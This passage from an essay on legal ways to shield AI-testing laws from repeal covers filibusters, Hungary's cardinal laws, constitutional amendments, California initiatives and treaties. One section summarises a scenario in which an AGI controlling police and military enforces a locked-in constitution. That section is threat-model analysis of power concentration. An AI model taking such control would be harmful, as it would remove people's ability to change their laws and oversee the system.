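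So there is a fair case for protecting the function and leaving the technical rules to an ordinary vote or to the regulator. But a hostile majority could keep the function and define "powerful" so narrowly that no model qualified. Drafters could reduce this risk by requiring, in the protected part, that testing always cover the most capable models on sale, however developers built them. Judges could then check the definition against that standard, though they would have to decide what "most capable" means.

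The calculation also favors entrenchment by assuming that the clause works. If the later majority can ignore it or cut the regulator's funding, Congress gets much less protection than the table shows. And 50 units may be far too low an estimate of the harm from a mistake about the function if a government comes to abuse its power over which models people may use.

### Machines that enforce a constitution

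Jefferson and Paine could assume that the dead need living people to carry out their wishes. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that this may stop being true after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. He draws on *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They say a feature of society becomes locked in at a given time if its long-run future was notably uncertain before then and has far fewer likely outcomes afterwards.

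The mechanism they describe would be the most complete entrenchment anyone has proposed. A dominant power writes a constitution and trains an AGI to enforce it. It gives the AGI control over the police and the army, or builds police and military robots that obey the constitution. It also stores copies of the AGI in several places in case someone destroys one. Because the working systems learn and change, the original is reloaded from time to time to check that they still follow the constitution. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

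Lock-in can begin without a permanent law. MacAskill imagines a world government that secures its power for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and uses those twenty to secure forty more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

This makes the choice about AI oversight harder, because it makes both errors more harmful. A strong regulator might stop a company or a government from acquiring such a system. But a government that wanted to stay in power could use the same regulator to forbid its opponents' models and approve its own. Robin Hanson makes a related criticism in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on Overcoming Bias, where he argues that MacAskill's plan for keeping the future open requires a central power strong enough to halt change for a while. If Congress entrenches anything, the limits on the regulator and the courts' power to review its decisions deserve at least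 as much protection as the regulator's power to block a release.

MacAskill himself quotes Jefferson's letter and recommends a similar rule. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he proposes that every major new law or institution should lapse after a set period, such as 20 years, unless the legislature reauthorises it. The period could also end after a certain amount of computation, in case AI speeds up events so much that 20 years is too long. He cites as a precedent Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. MacAskill says the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

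Madison's reply to Jefferson also applies here. If the whole example Act had an expiry date, developers who couldn't get it repealed might still block its renewal, and the testing would stop on a date they had known for years. The Act could instead put an expiry date only on its two-thirds clause. For ten years, if the clause held, a bare majority could not abolish the testing function. After that, 51 senators could, and if they didn't, Paine would have counted that as consent.

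## Supermajority votes and rules of procedure

Even without a two-thirds clause, 51 senators would struggle to abolish the testing function. The Senate's rules require 60 votes to end debate on most bills, which makes existing statutes harder to repeal, whether or not they were designed to be entrenched.

The supermajority requirements that courts enforced in *Harris* and *Ranasinghe* came from constitutions, so an ordinary majority couldn't waive them. The US Constitution also sets a few, such as the two-thirds vote in each house needed to override a president's veto. But it leaves most procedure to the two houses, each of which may "determine the Rules of its Proceedings". A house can usually change or waive the rules it makes, and courts rarely stop it.

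### How the filibuster protects existing laws

A filibuster is an attempt to block a bill by preventing the Senate from ending debate on it. Senators no longer have to talk through the night to do this. *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (Greene, 2026) explains that a minority can vote against closing the debate, and the bill never reaches a final vote. The Senate's defenders reconcile the practice with Article I by arguing that the final vote still takes only a simple majority.

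A bill to repeal a law usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, like any other bill, so 41 senators can usually save a law that the other 59 want to abolish. The law itself normally needed 60 votes to pass. Rappaport and McGinnis recommend roughly this symmetry between passage and repeal, but with a two-thirds threshold.

The threshold gives much less protection to a regulator's budget. If Congress has to approve the money every year, the regulator's supporters need 60 Senate votes each time to pass the spending bill. The threshold also doesn't protect the regulator's recent rules, because the Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets simple majorities of both houses cancel them, subject to the president's veto.

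### Repeal through the budget

Budget reconciliation is the main way around the filibuster. Congress first adopts a budget resolution that instructs committees to change spending or revenue by set amounts. The committees' proposals go into a single bill, which senators can't filibuster because the law limits Senate debate on it to 20 hours.

The Byrd rule, named after Senator Robert Byrd, is the main limit on what a majority can put into such a bill. It excludes "extraneous" provisions, including any that have no effect on spending or revenue, or whose budgetary effect is merely incidental to their policy. It also excludes changes to Social Security and provisions that would increase the deficit beyond the years the bill covers. The rule applies only if a senator objects to a provision. The Senate's non-partisan parliamentarian then advises on whether the provision breaks the rule, and if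 it does, keeping it takes 60 votes.

Republicans ran into these limits in 2017, when they controlled both houses and the presidency but had only 52 senators. They tried to repeal much of the Affordable Care Act through reconciliation, and lost the decisive vote by 51 to 49. That December they used a reconciliation bill on taxes to cut the Act's penalty for going without health insurance to zero, but left the legal duty to have insurance in place.

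A hostile majority could try the same with the example Act. Abolishing the duty to test AI models would almost certainly break the Byrd rule, because the duty regulates private companies and has little effect on the budget. Cancelling money that Congress had already given the regulator would be much easier. Cutting to zero the fines for releasing an untested model is a harder case. The health insurance penalty raised billions of dollars, but these fines might raise very little, so the parliamentarian could well call the lost revenue incidental.

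Legislators can sometimes get past the rule by attaching a policy to a grant. In 2025, Republican senators rewrote a proposed ban on state AI regulation as a condition on federal broadband money. The parliamentarian let it stay in the reconciliation bill, but the Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

### How a simple majority changed the rule

Under the Senate's written rules, the filibuster is harder to change than any statute. Ending debate on a change to those rules takes two thirds of the senators voting, which is more than the 60 votes needed for an ordinary bill. The rules also carry over from one Congress to the next, so a new majority inherits them.

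Democrats got around this in November 2013, when Republicans were blocking President Obama's nominees. The Democratic leader, Harry Reid, claimed that a simple majority could end debate on any nomination below the Supreme Court. The presiding officer correctly rejected the claim, since the written rule required three fifths. Reid appealed to the full Senate, which can overturn such a ruling by a simple majority, and it did so by 52 votes to 48. Republicans used the same method in April 2017 to extend the change to Supreme Court nominees, again by 52 to 48. Both times the Senate changed its interpretation of the rule without amending the text.

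On 1 December 2026, Greene reported that most bills still needed 60 votes in the Senate. President Trump had pressed Republican senators that summer to abolish the threshold and pass a voter identification bill, and some of them put their positions in writing, according to Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026). Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats from January 2027, their largest majority since 2009, and they disagree about the threshold. Some want reform because it blocks popular bills, while others value the power it gives a minority because they expect to be in the minority again.

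The filibuster is a formal rule, but it lasts only as long as enough senators in each majority would rather keep it than win the vote in front of them. Anyone who relies on it to protect an AI law is assuming that no majority will ever want to repeal that law enough to give up the filibuster.

### A House rule and the courts

Supporters of the example Act might move its last clause out of the statute and into the rules of the two houses. The House of Representatives did something similar in January 1995, when a new Republican majority adopted a rule requiring approval by three fifths of the members voting for any increase in federal income tax rates. With all 435 members voting, that raised the threshold from 218 votes to 261.

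Twenty-seven representatives sued, along with six of their constituents and the League of Women Voters. They argued that under Article I a bill passes by a simple majority. In *Skaggs v. Carle* (1997), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, dismissed the case by two votes to one without ruling on that argument. The plaintiffs had to show a real injury, and the court found none because 218 members who wanted to raise taxes could still do so by repealing the rule with a simple majority or waiving it for a particular bill. The House had already waived it at least four times in two years.

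The House therefore won by showing that it could easily get around its own rule. Democrats dropped the rule after they took the House in 2019, and Republicans restored it in 2023.

Chief Judge Edwards dissented and would have struck down the rule, because he thought it weakened each member's vote whether or not a majority could remove it. In *David E. Skaggs v. Robin H. Carle*, he points out that the original Constitution requires a supermajority in seven specific cases, and ordinary legislation is not one of them. Under the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, major decisions needed nine of the thirteen states, and delegates to the convention of 1787 complained about the results. They voted down a proposal to require, until 1808, a two-thirds vote for laws on shipping. Edwards added that if a house could set its own threshold, it could choose nine tenths, and California's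 representatives alone could then block any bill.

His historical argument is strong, and it would also count against the example Act's clause. But his view of who may sue has become harder to defend. Two months after *Skaggs*, the Supreme Court ruled in *Raines v. Byrd* that members of Congress could not challenge a law on the ground that it reduced their legislative power. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Participation in Article III Courts* describes the decision as having a chilling effect on such suits.

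A two-thirds rule for AI bills would probably end up like the tax rule. No court would strike it down, but the first majority that wanted to repeal the example Act would start by waiving the rule.

### Counting the votes for repeal

If Congress ignores the last clause, the number of votes needed to repeal the example Act depends mostly on the president and on what the majority does about the filibuster. The figures below assume that every seat is filled and every member votes.

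| Situation | House votes for repeal | Senate votes for repeal |
|---|---|---|
| President signs, and the 60-vote threshold stands | 218 | 60 |
| President signs, and the majority has abolished the threshold | 218 | 51 |
| President signs a reconciliation bill, which can reach only the budgetary parts | 218 | 51 |
| President vetoes the repeal | 290 | 67 |

(Where 51 votes are enough, 50 will do if the vice president breaks the tie in favour of repeal.)

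The last row has the same numbers as the two-thirds clause. While a president who supports the Act is in office, the constitutional veto already gives it all the protection its drafters were trying to add, and no court doubts that the veto is valid. Thirty-four senators or 146 representatives can sustain a veto. No party has held 67 Senate seats since the 1960s, so an override nearly always needs votes from the president's own party.

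The Act is in danger when a party that dislikes it holds the House, the Senate and the presidency. Even then, that party will probably lack 60 senators. Since 1979 only the Democrats have had that many, counting allied independents, and only for some months in 2009 and early 2010. A hostile party with 53 senators would have to win over seven opponents, settle for what reconciliation allows, or abolish the filibuster.

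The same obstacles would make the Act hard to improve. If it were already law in January 2027 and all 56 Democratic senators wanted to tighten its definition of a powerful model, they would need four Republicans to end debate. If President Trump vetoed the bill, they would need eleven Republicans to override him, as well as two thirds of the House. Abolishing the filibuster would remove only the first obstacle. Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) argues more generally that the veto could leave even sweeping reform without effect until 2029.

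### Hungary's cardinal laws

Hungary put its supermajority requirement in the constitution, where a government with an ordinary majority couldn't waive it. Molnár (2026) explains in *Orbán meg akarta kötni a következő tíz kormány kezét* ("Orbán wanted to tie the hands of the next ten governments") that certain statutes, known as cardinal laws, need the votes of two thirds of the members present.

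Hungary's two-thirds requirement dates from the country's transition to democracy. The legal scholar Beáta Bakó writes in Verfassungsblog's *The Big Lie of Two Thirds Majority* (2026) that it was meant to make parties compromise on matters such as elections, the courts and citizenship. In 2010, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two thirds of the seats and no longer had to compromise. It wrote a new constitution, the Fundamental Law, and extended the requirement to ordinary policy, including pensions and some taxes. The constitution came to list around 35 areas for cardinal laws, according to Gizińska's *Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power* (2026).

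Fidesz also gave long terms to the heads of courts and oversight bodies, and a Budget Council could veto the state budget. If parliament had no budget by the end of March, the president could dissolve it. A new government might therefore win an election, be unable to change the tax system, and then lose office because Fidesz's appointees had blocked its budget.

The Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, had objected in 2011. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Opinion on the Draft Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026) quotes its warning that democracy depends on a "permanent ability to change". The commission accepted special majorities for the core of fundamental rights, judicial guarantees and parliamentary procedure, but thought that requiring them for detailed policy would leave little for elections to decide.

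Fidesz stayed in power for 15 years, so its cardinal laws were not tested on an opposing government. On 12 April 2026 it lost to Tisza, a new centre-right party led by Péter Magyar. According to ConstitutionNet's *Out of Illiberal Christian Democracy*, Tisza won 53 per cent of the vote and 141 of the 199 seats, more than the 133 needed for a two-thirds majority.

Fidesz had helped produce that result by abolishing the second round of voting in single-member districts and giving the winners there extra votes towards their party's list. These changes favoured whichever party came first. If seats had been proportional to votes, Tisza would have won about 105, enough to govern but 28 short of two thirds. The cardinal laws would then have stayed in place, at least until the next election.

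With 141 seats, Tisza could dismantle them. Its first constitutional amendment, in June, barred Orbán from returning as prime minister and provided for abolishing the Sovereignty Protection Office, which Fidesz had set up in 2023 to investigate foreign influence. The constitution required an independent body of this kind, a protection similar to what supporters of an AI regulator might want. Telex's *Viktor Orbán would never be able to serve as prime minister again* (2026) described two steps for removing the office, first repealing the constitutional clause and then the 2023 Act.

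The next amendment, the seventeenth since the Fundamental Law took effect, dealt with the cardinal laws. It passed on 13 July by 139 votes to 6 while the 52 members of Fidesz and its ally stayed away, according to Népszava's *Megszavazták az Alaptörvény 17. módosítását, Sulyok Tamás búcsúzhat a köztársasági elnöki posztjától* (2026). Gizińska lists tax policy, public finances, state assets and farmland sales among the subjects the amendment released from the two-thirds requirement. It also abolished the Budget Council's veto and ended the term of the president, Tamás Sulyok, who signed it five days after the vote, Euronews reported. The process took 26 days from the publication of the draft.

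Tisza didn't need this change, since it could already amend any cardinal law. According to Molnár, the government said the requirement needlessly restricted majorities too small to amend the constitution. The proposal kept the requirement for subjects the government considered essential to a stable democracy, such as voting rights and the Constitutional Court.

Lawyers at the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights organisation, welcomed the change for taxes and pensions. They were less sure about applying it to the central bank, the State Audit Office and the authority that protects information rights, which the draft also covered. The draft would also have ended the constitutional status of independent regulators from January 2027, with almost no explanation. An AI regulator would have been at risk too, because it would have depended on the same kind of clause.

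According to Verfassungsblog's *Constitutional Politics in Action* (2026), the Constitutional Court rejected challenges to other parts of the two amendments in August because the petitions asked it to review the content of a constitutional amendment, which it is not allowed to do.

Tisza won two thirds of the seats in the 2026 election, so the election did not test whether Fidesz's cardinal laws could restrain a rival government with an ordinary majority. It did show that the threshold was too low to force a compromise. One party has won two thirds of the single chamber in each of the last five elections. Writing for Verfassungsblog, Bakó therefore wants fewer cardinal laws and approval from outside parliament for the most important decisions, such as a referendum on changes to electoral law.

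Tisza has said it wants an electoral system in which no party is likely to win a two-thirds majority, according to Noviny.sk's *Maďarská strana Tisza plánuje zmenu. Chce obmedziť možnosť získať ústavnú väčšinu* (2026). The party also plans a new constitution. In *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*, Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek (2026) expect that process to take a year or more and end in a referendum. Both plans answer Bakó's complaint. But if Tisza writes the constitution while it has two thirds of the seats, and its electoral law then keeps every later party below that share, the new constitution could be much harder to undo than Orbán's was.

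## Constitutional amendments and laws made by voters

Once the Tisza party held two thirds of the seats in Hungary's single-chamber parliament, it could rewrite the constitution without anyone else's votes. Amending the US Constitution requires the agreement of far more people, most of them outside Congress.

### What Article V requires

Under Article V of the Constitution, two thirds of each house of Congress can propose an amendment, which takes effect if three quarters of the states, now 38 of the 50, ratify it. The president cannot veto it. Two thirds of the state legislatures can also make Congress call a convention to propose amendments, but they never have.

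The first step takes the same two-thirds votes as repeal under the last clause of the example Act. The second step is harder because 13 states can block an amendment. Every state except Nebraska has two legislative chambers that must both agree, so one unwilling chamber in each of 13 states is enough. Each main party controls at least one chamber in many more than 13 states, so an amendment needs support from both parties.

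In 1972 Congress proposed the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have guaranteed equal rights regardless of sex, by 354 votes to 24 in the House and 84 to 8 in the Senate. Only 35 states had ratified it when its deadline passed ten years later. Lepore (2024), in *The Philosophy of Amendment*, considers the Constitution effectively unamendable since 1971 and blames political polarisation and, less obviously, the rise of originalism, the view that judges should follow the text's original meaning. (The one later amendment, ratified in 1992, had been waiting since 1789.)

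A constitutional amendment protecting AI oversight would have to be ratified by 38 states, which would take overwhelming support in both parties. An ordinary statute would be safe while that support lasted, so the amendment would start to matter only after the support was gone.

### Prohibition and the definition of beer

The Eighteenth Amendment, ratified in January 1919, banned the manufacture, sale and transport of "intoxicating liquors" from January 1920. In 1930 its Senate sponsor, Morris Sheppard, said repeal was as likely as a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail. The Twenty-first Amendment repealed it on 5 December 1933. The Eighteenth is still the only amendment ever repealed.

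Support for Prohibition had fallen as people saw the crime and evasion that came with the ban, and the Depression made the lost alcohol taxes and jobs harder to accept. In December 1932 a repeal proposal fell six votes short of two thirds in the House. Congress passed one in February 1933 and sent it to special state conventions, because opponents of Prohibition feared that rural legislators would block it. The conventions ratified it in under ten months.

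Prohibition was weakening well before that. New York repealed its own enforcement law in 1923, which left enforcement there to a small federal force. The amendment never defined "intoxicating", and Congress set the limit at half of one per cent alcohol by ordinary statute in 1919. In March 1933, with the amendment still in force, Congress legalised beer of 3.2 per cent.

Congress could have raised the limit by a simple majority in any year of the 1920s, subject to the president's veto, so the ban stayed strict mostly because of politics. Public opinion had moved so far that Article V delayed formal repeal by only months.

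An AI amendment could be weakened in the same way. If it required a public test of every powerful model, Congress would still have to define "powerful" by ordinary statute, and courts would probably give it considerable latitude on a technical question. They would be even less likely to order Congress to pay for the tests than to reject its definition.

The drafters could instead write an amendment that lets Congress protect AI safety statutes with a two-thirds clause. This would fix the legal defect in the example Act, but it would also need ratification by 38 states, and Congress could still set the regulator's budget by an ordinary vote.

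### Provisions that nobody may amend

Some constitutions go further than Article V. Germany's Basic Law of 1949 normally allows amendment by two thirds of both federal chambers. Article 79(3) forbids any amendment that affects the division of the country into states, their part in making federal law, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy. Albert, in *America's Amoral Constitution*, draws the contrast with the United States, where he finds "no right is absolute, and no rule is unamendable". (Article V does say that no state may lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent.)

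Germany's Federal Constitutional Court treats Article 79(3) as binding law. In 2004 it upheld an amendment that allowed police to bug private homes, reading it in light of human dignity, but found much of the statute implementing it unconstitutional. The clause can therefore restrain a state that wants to use AI to watch people in their homes. It gives much less protection to a regulator that tests commercial models, since abolishing those tests is very unlikely to violate human dignity or end democracy.

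Even this protection lasts only as long as the constitution does. Under Article 146, the Basic Law will lapse when the German people freely adopt a new constitution. John Locke's 1669 constitution for Carolina was supposed to be unalterable, but the colony's owners revised it several times and then abandoned it.

### How long constitutions last

To find out what keeps constitutions alive, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, traced 792 of them in independent countries from 1789 to 2006. By then 518 had been replaced, 82 suspended and 192 were still in force. Half die by the age of 18, and only 19 per cent reach 50. (Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, gives 19 years as the halfway point, which happens to be Jefferson's figure.)

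They used a statistical model to estimate a constitution's risk of ending in each year from events such as coups and defeat in war, the country's circumstances, and the constitution's design. To measure how easy a constitution is to amend, they estimated how different amendment procedures affect the chance of an amendment in a typical year, with other factors held at their averages. They didn't just count amendments, because a country in turmoil may both amend and replace its constitution often.

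Flexible constitutions lasted much longer. One that was one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, against 13 per cent for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend. Elkins and his colleagues suggest that leaders who can't amend a constitution may discard it. Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela faced legislatures that would not pass their amendments, and both replaced the whole constitution with one that gave presidents more time in office. Elkins's two colleagues also credit flexibility for the survival of Norway's constitution of 1814, according to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014).

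This evidence is about whole constitutions, and protecting a single clause is a different problem. An easily amended constitution may last for centuries because each generation removes the clauses it dislikes. Making a clause harder to amend protects it from that, but may raise the chance that the country replaces the whole constitution. Amendment is the much larger danger in the United States, where replacement is very unlikely, but it may not be in a country that replaces its constitution every generation.

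A new constitution can keep parts of the old one. Elkins and his colleagues compared texts on 92 features and found a correlation of 0.53 between a replacement and its predecessor. When a constitution was only amended, the correlation between its text before and after a year of amendments was 0.98, so most provisions survive most rounds of amendment.

Versteeg and Zackin (2016), in *Constitutions Unentrenched*, question whether constitutional drafters want entrenchment. Using data on democratic national constitutions and those of the American states, they find that most are revised often. California, for instance, has amended its 1879 constitution more than 500 times, while the US Constitution has 27 amendments. They also examine when different regions moved away from highly entrenched constitutions and the politics of the time. In each case, they argue, drafters distrusted the judges and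 officials who would apply the text, so they wrote detailed instructions and kept updating them.

That approach could suit AI, because a broad principle would leave judges to decide what counts as a dangerous model. But the updates would have to come quickly. California usually puts measures to its voters every two years, and at the slowest rate Barnett cites, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability would fall by a factor of nine in that time. Dixon and Landau's *Tiered Constitutional Design* favours making most provisions fairly easy to change and giving a few stronger protection. Under that design, the example Act's duty to test would get the stronger protection, while its technical definitions would be easier to change.

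### Statutes that only voters can repeal

In California, supporters of a law can put it directly to the voters by collecting enough signatures. For the 2026 ballot they needed 546,651 signatures for a statute and 874,641 for a constitutional amendment. Either passes with a simple majority of the votes cast.

California's constitution bars the legislature from amending or repealing even a statute made by voters without their approval, unless the statute itself allows it. In *People v. Kelly* (2010), the California Supreme Court held that legislators had unlawfully amended a voter-made medical marijuana law by limiting how much a patient could possess without risking conviction.

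This is the strongest protection available to a law that never needed a supermajority. Like the referendum clause in *Trethowan*, it works because a higher law limits the legislature. It doesn't bind the voters, who can repeal the law at a later election, so Paine would have had less reason to object.

### Proposition 24 and the privacy agency

The closest existing model for the example Act is Proposition 24, a privacy law that 56 per cent of California's voters approved in November 2020. Its main backer was Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer. In 2018 he had withdrawn an earlier initiative in exchange for a privacy statute, which business groups then lobbied the legislature to weaken. Proposition 24 was partly an attempt to protect the law from that lobbying.

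Proposition 24 created the California Privacy Protection Agency, which has a five-member board. The governor appoints two members, and the attorney general and the leaders of the two legislative houses appoint one each. The law itself grants the agency $10 million a year, adjusted for the cost of living, so the agency receives that sum even if legislators want to give it nothing, though they can add to it.

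Simple majorities of both houses can amend Proposition 24 with the governor's signature, but only if the changes are consistent with its purposes and further them. Legislators can therefore easily strengthen privacy rights but can't abolish them. Some changes are harder to classify because the stated purposes include considering the effect on business and innovation, and courts have to settle disputes about them.

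Proposition 24 also required the agency to write rules on automated decisions, including people's rights to opt out and to learn how a system reached its result. The agency's early drafts covered many tools that only assist human decision-makers. Businesses objected, and Governor Gavin Newsom and a group of legislators urged the agency to narrow the rules. The version it adopted in July 2025 covers technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing.

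Nobody had to amend the statute to get this result. Board members serve at the pleasure of whoever appointed them, so the agency was open to ordinary political pressure even though the law was protected. But Mactaggart, who by then sat on the board, also thought the early drafts went too far, so calling this erosion would be too simple.

Companies can use the same protection. On the day Proposition 24 passed, voters also approved Proposition 22, which lets companies such as Uber treat their drivers as contractors rather than employees. The companies behind it spent about $200 million on the campaign. The legislature can amend the measure only by a seven-eighths vote in each house (70 of 80 Assembly members and 35 of 40 senators), and again only to further its purposes. The state's Supreme Court upheld the measure in 2024.

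### Sick leave in Missouri

Missouri's voters can also make statutes, but its constitution lets the legislature repeal them like any others. In November 2024 about 58 per cent of voters approved Proposition A, which raised the minimum wage and required employers to provide paid sick leave. The leave requirement began on 1 May 2025. Legislators passed a bill to repeal it that month, the governor signed the bill in July, and the requirement ended on 28 August.

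The campaign could have proposed a constitutional amendment, which required more signatures but the same simple majority of voters. The legislature would then have needed voters' approval to remove it. For an AI law in Missouri, the choice between a statute and an amendment would matter far more than any clause about repeal.

### AI on the ballot

Ballotpedia (2025) reported that by December 2025 Californians had filed five proposed initiatives on AI for the 2026 ballot. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, proposed the first, which would have kept minors away from certain chatbots. OpenAI then filed a rival initiative that largely repeated existing law, according to CalMatters (2026). Under both initiatives, whichever won more votes would prevail.

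In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) announced that the measure would require companies to estimate users' ages, ban advertising aimed at children and stop chatbots from simulating romance with them. CalMatters described it as an amendment to the state constitution, while Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative* called it a change to state law.

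Other child-safety groups objected to making these terms permanent. In March, EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, joined a coalition that asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure. EPIC argued that the measure "cements child-safety protections that are too narrow" and would limit families' ability to sue. Whether or not that criticism was fair, a developer has an obvious reason to prefer a modest rule that legislators can't easily tighten.

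The measure appears not to have reached the ballot. Californians voted on 14 propositions in November 2026, and *What we know about results in all 14 California ballot propositions* (Echelman, 2026) highlights subjects including a tax on billionaires, voter identification and environmental reviews, but not AI. The campaigns together spent a record of nearly $1 billion. An AI company could afford to finance the repeal of a testing law made by voters.

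In New Hampshire, three Republicans proposed a constitutional amendment in the opposite direction, providing that "the right of individuals to use computation resources shall not be infringed". If adopted, a developer could have cited it against a state testing rule. Plural Policy's *CACR 6* (2025) records a House committee's 17 to 0 vote against it, and the full House rejected it on 7 January 2026. It would have needed the support of 60 per cent of each legislative chamber and then two thirds of the voters.

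Greece's government has proposed a constitutional clause that would require AI to serve individual freedom and the wellbeing of society, according to The Press Project's *New Democracy proposes changes to 30 constitutional articles*. Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis presented the proposal in May 2026 as a way to protect future generations.

Greek amendments must pass through two parliaments with an election between them. One parliament must approve the proposal with at least 180 of 300 votes and the other with at least 151, in either order. The opposition refused to cooperate, and Skai.gr's *Συνταγματική Αναθεώρηση* (2026) ("Constitutional revision") reports that on 16 September every provision advanced but none reached 180 votes. The AI clause will therefore need 180 votes in the next parliament. The delay between the two votes makes it harder for one party to entrench a law in a moment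 of alarm.

An opinion article in To Vima warns that talk of putting AI in Greece's constitution may be a placeholder rather than a legal commitment. The proposed wording gives some support to that worry, because a future government could abolish every AI test in the country and still claim that AI served the wellbeing of society.

### How federal law overrides a state constitution

An American state can't protect an AI law from Congress, however firmly its voters entrench it. Under Article VI of the US Constitution, valid federal law is supreme, "any Thing in the Constitution or Laws of any State to the Contrary notwithstanding". Congress can expressly displace, or pre-empt, state law. Courts can also infer pre-emption when federal law regulates a field so fully that it leaves no room for state law, or when the two laws conflict.

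In 2011, Ohio voters tried to resist the federal Affordable Care Act. They voted about two to one to amend the state constitution to say that no law could compel anyone to buy health insurance. The Act's insurance requirement still took effect in Ohio.

Congress faces some limits. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the US Supreme Court struck down a federal law that barred states from authorising sports betting, because Congress may not tell state legislatures what laws to pass, though it may regulate people and companies. A bill that only ordered states not to regulate AI might face the same objection. Congress could avoid this by giving developers a federal right to release their models without state approval.

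That bill would need only ordinary majorities, plus the usual 60 senators to end debate, and it would override a state provision that 80 per cent of voters had approved. 41 senators could then block its repeal. Attempts to pre-empt state AI laws are already under way in Washington, so this is a practical risk for anyone drafting such a law.

### The example Act as a California initiative

If supporters of the example Act gave up on Congress, they could put it to California's voters instead, copying most of Proposition 24. The measure would create a testing agency, grant it a fixed sum every year, and let legislators amend the measure by simple majority only if the change made testing more effective. The agency would define "powerful" and update the definition, so correcting a number in it would not require an election.

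The drafters should improve on Proposition 24 by giving board members fixed terms and letting their appointers remove them only for misconduct. They might also write the duty to test into the state constitution, so that a later statute passed by voters could not override it. They would then need another 328,000 signatures at the 2026 figures.

A hostile legislature could not repeal this version of the Act, but developers could pay for a repeal campaign and win over a bare majority of voters, or they could persuade Congress to pre-empt the duty to test.

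Rules about the state's own purchases would be safer from pre-emption, because courts generally treat a state differently when it is buying than when it is regulating a market. The drafters could add a separate section that forbids California's agencies to buy any model that has not passed the test. This section would not stop a developer from selling an untested model to everyone else.

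## Treaties and European Union law

A country's treaty obligations continue after an election changes the majority in its legislature. Suppose the United States and several allies each promise by treaty to test powerful AI models before their release, and Congress passes the example Act to keep that promise. If a later Congress repeals the Act, the United States breaks the treaty, but American developers can legally stop testing.

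### When a valid statute breaks a treaty

The general rules on treaties are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969. The United States has never ratified it but accepts much of it as customary law. Under Article 26, every treaty in force binds its parties, who must perform it in good faith. Under Article 27, a country can't excuse a breach by pointing to its own law, including a repeal by its legislature.

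These rules govern relations between countries, but they don't settle what a national judge should do when a statute conflicts with a treaty. The US Supreme Court answered that question for American courts in *Whitney v. Robertson* (1888). Importers of Dominican sugar objected to paying duty on it, because a treaty promised Dominican goods treatment as good as any other country's and Hawaiian sugar was entering duty-free. The court thought the treaty didn't cover the special terms Hawaii had bargained for, but said the importers would lose even if it did, because Congress had passed the law imposing the duty after the treaty. The Constitution gives treaties and federal statutes equal rank, so when they conflict "the one last in date will control the other". The court said the Dominican government could take any complaint to the president.

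A later treaty can likewise override an earlier statute, but only if it is self-executing, meaning that courts can apply it without further legislation, and many treaties are not. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to review the cases of 51 Mexicans whom the authorities had not told of their right to contact their consulate. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court accepted that international law required the country to comply. But it held that American courts could not enforce that obligation without an Act of Congress, and Texas executed José Medellín that August.

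Joining a treaty requires the approval of two thirds of the senators present, so supporters of the example Act might need 67 Senate votes for a treaty that a later statute could override with 51. Congress can instead approve an international agreement by ordinary majorities, as it did with the North American Free Trade Agreement, but a later statute can override that kind of agreement too.

A treaty does give some protection against careless repeal. In 1987 Congress banned the Palestine Liberation Organization from keeping an office in the United States, "notwithstanding any provision of law to the contrary". The organisation had a mission to the United Nations in New York, which a 1947 agreement obliged the United States to permit. A federal judge refused to close the mission because Congress had not clearly said that it meant to override the agreement. A testing treaty might protect the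 example Act from a vague later law in the same way, but not from an explicit repeal, even one of a single line.

In Britain, ministers make treaties, but a treaty changes domestic law only if Parliament passes a statute to give it effect. Otherwise ministers could legislate by signing agreements abroad. A British AI treaty would therefore need a statute like the example Act to change domestic law, and judges would apply a later repeal of that statute even though it put Britain in breach of the treaty.

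Treaty partners can still punish a breach. In September 2020 the British government introduced a bill that would have let ministers override parts of its withdrawal agreement with the European Union. A minister admitted that the bill would break international law "in a very specific and limited way". The EU began legal action, and the House of Lords removed the offending clauses. In December the government agreed to drop them, after the two sides had settled how the agreement would work. Parliament had the power to pass the clauses throughout, but the government backed down partly because it wanted a trade deal with the EU. An AI treaty would need partners with similar leverage.

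### Leaving a treaty

A country can avoid breaking a treaty by withdrawing from it first. Article 54 of the Vienna Convention allows withdrawal on the treaty's own terms, or at any time with every party's consent. If the treaty has no terms for withdrawal, Article 56 bars a country from withdrawing without the others' consent unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so. A country withdrawing under either exception must give at least twelve months' notice.

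The United Nations applied this rule in 1997, when North Korea announced that it was leaving the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The covenant has no exit clause, and the UN replied that North Korea could not leave unless all the other parties agreed. North Korea is still a party, but this has done very little to protect its people's civil and political rights.

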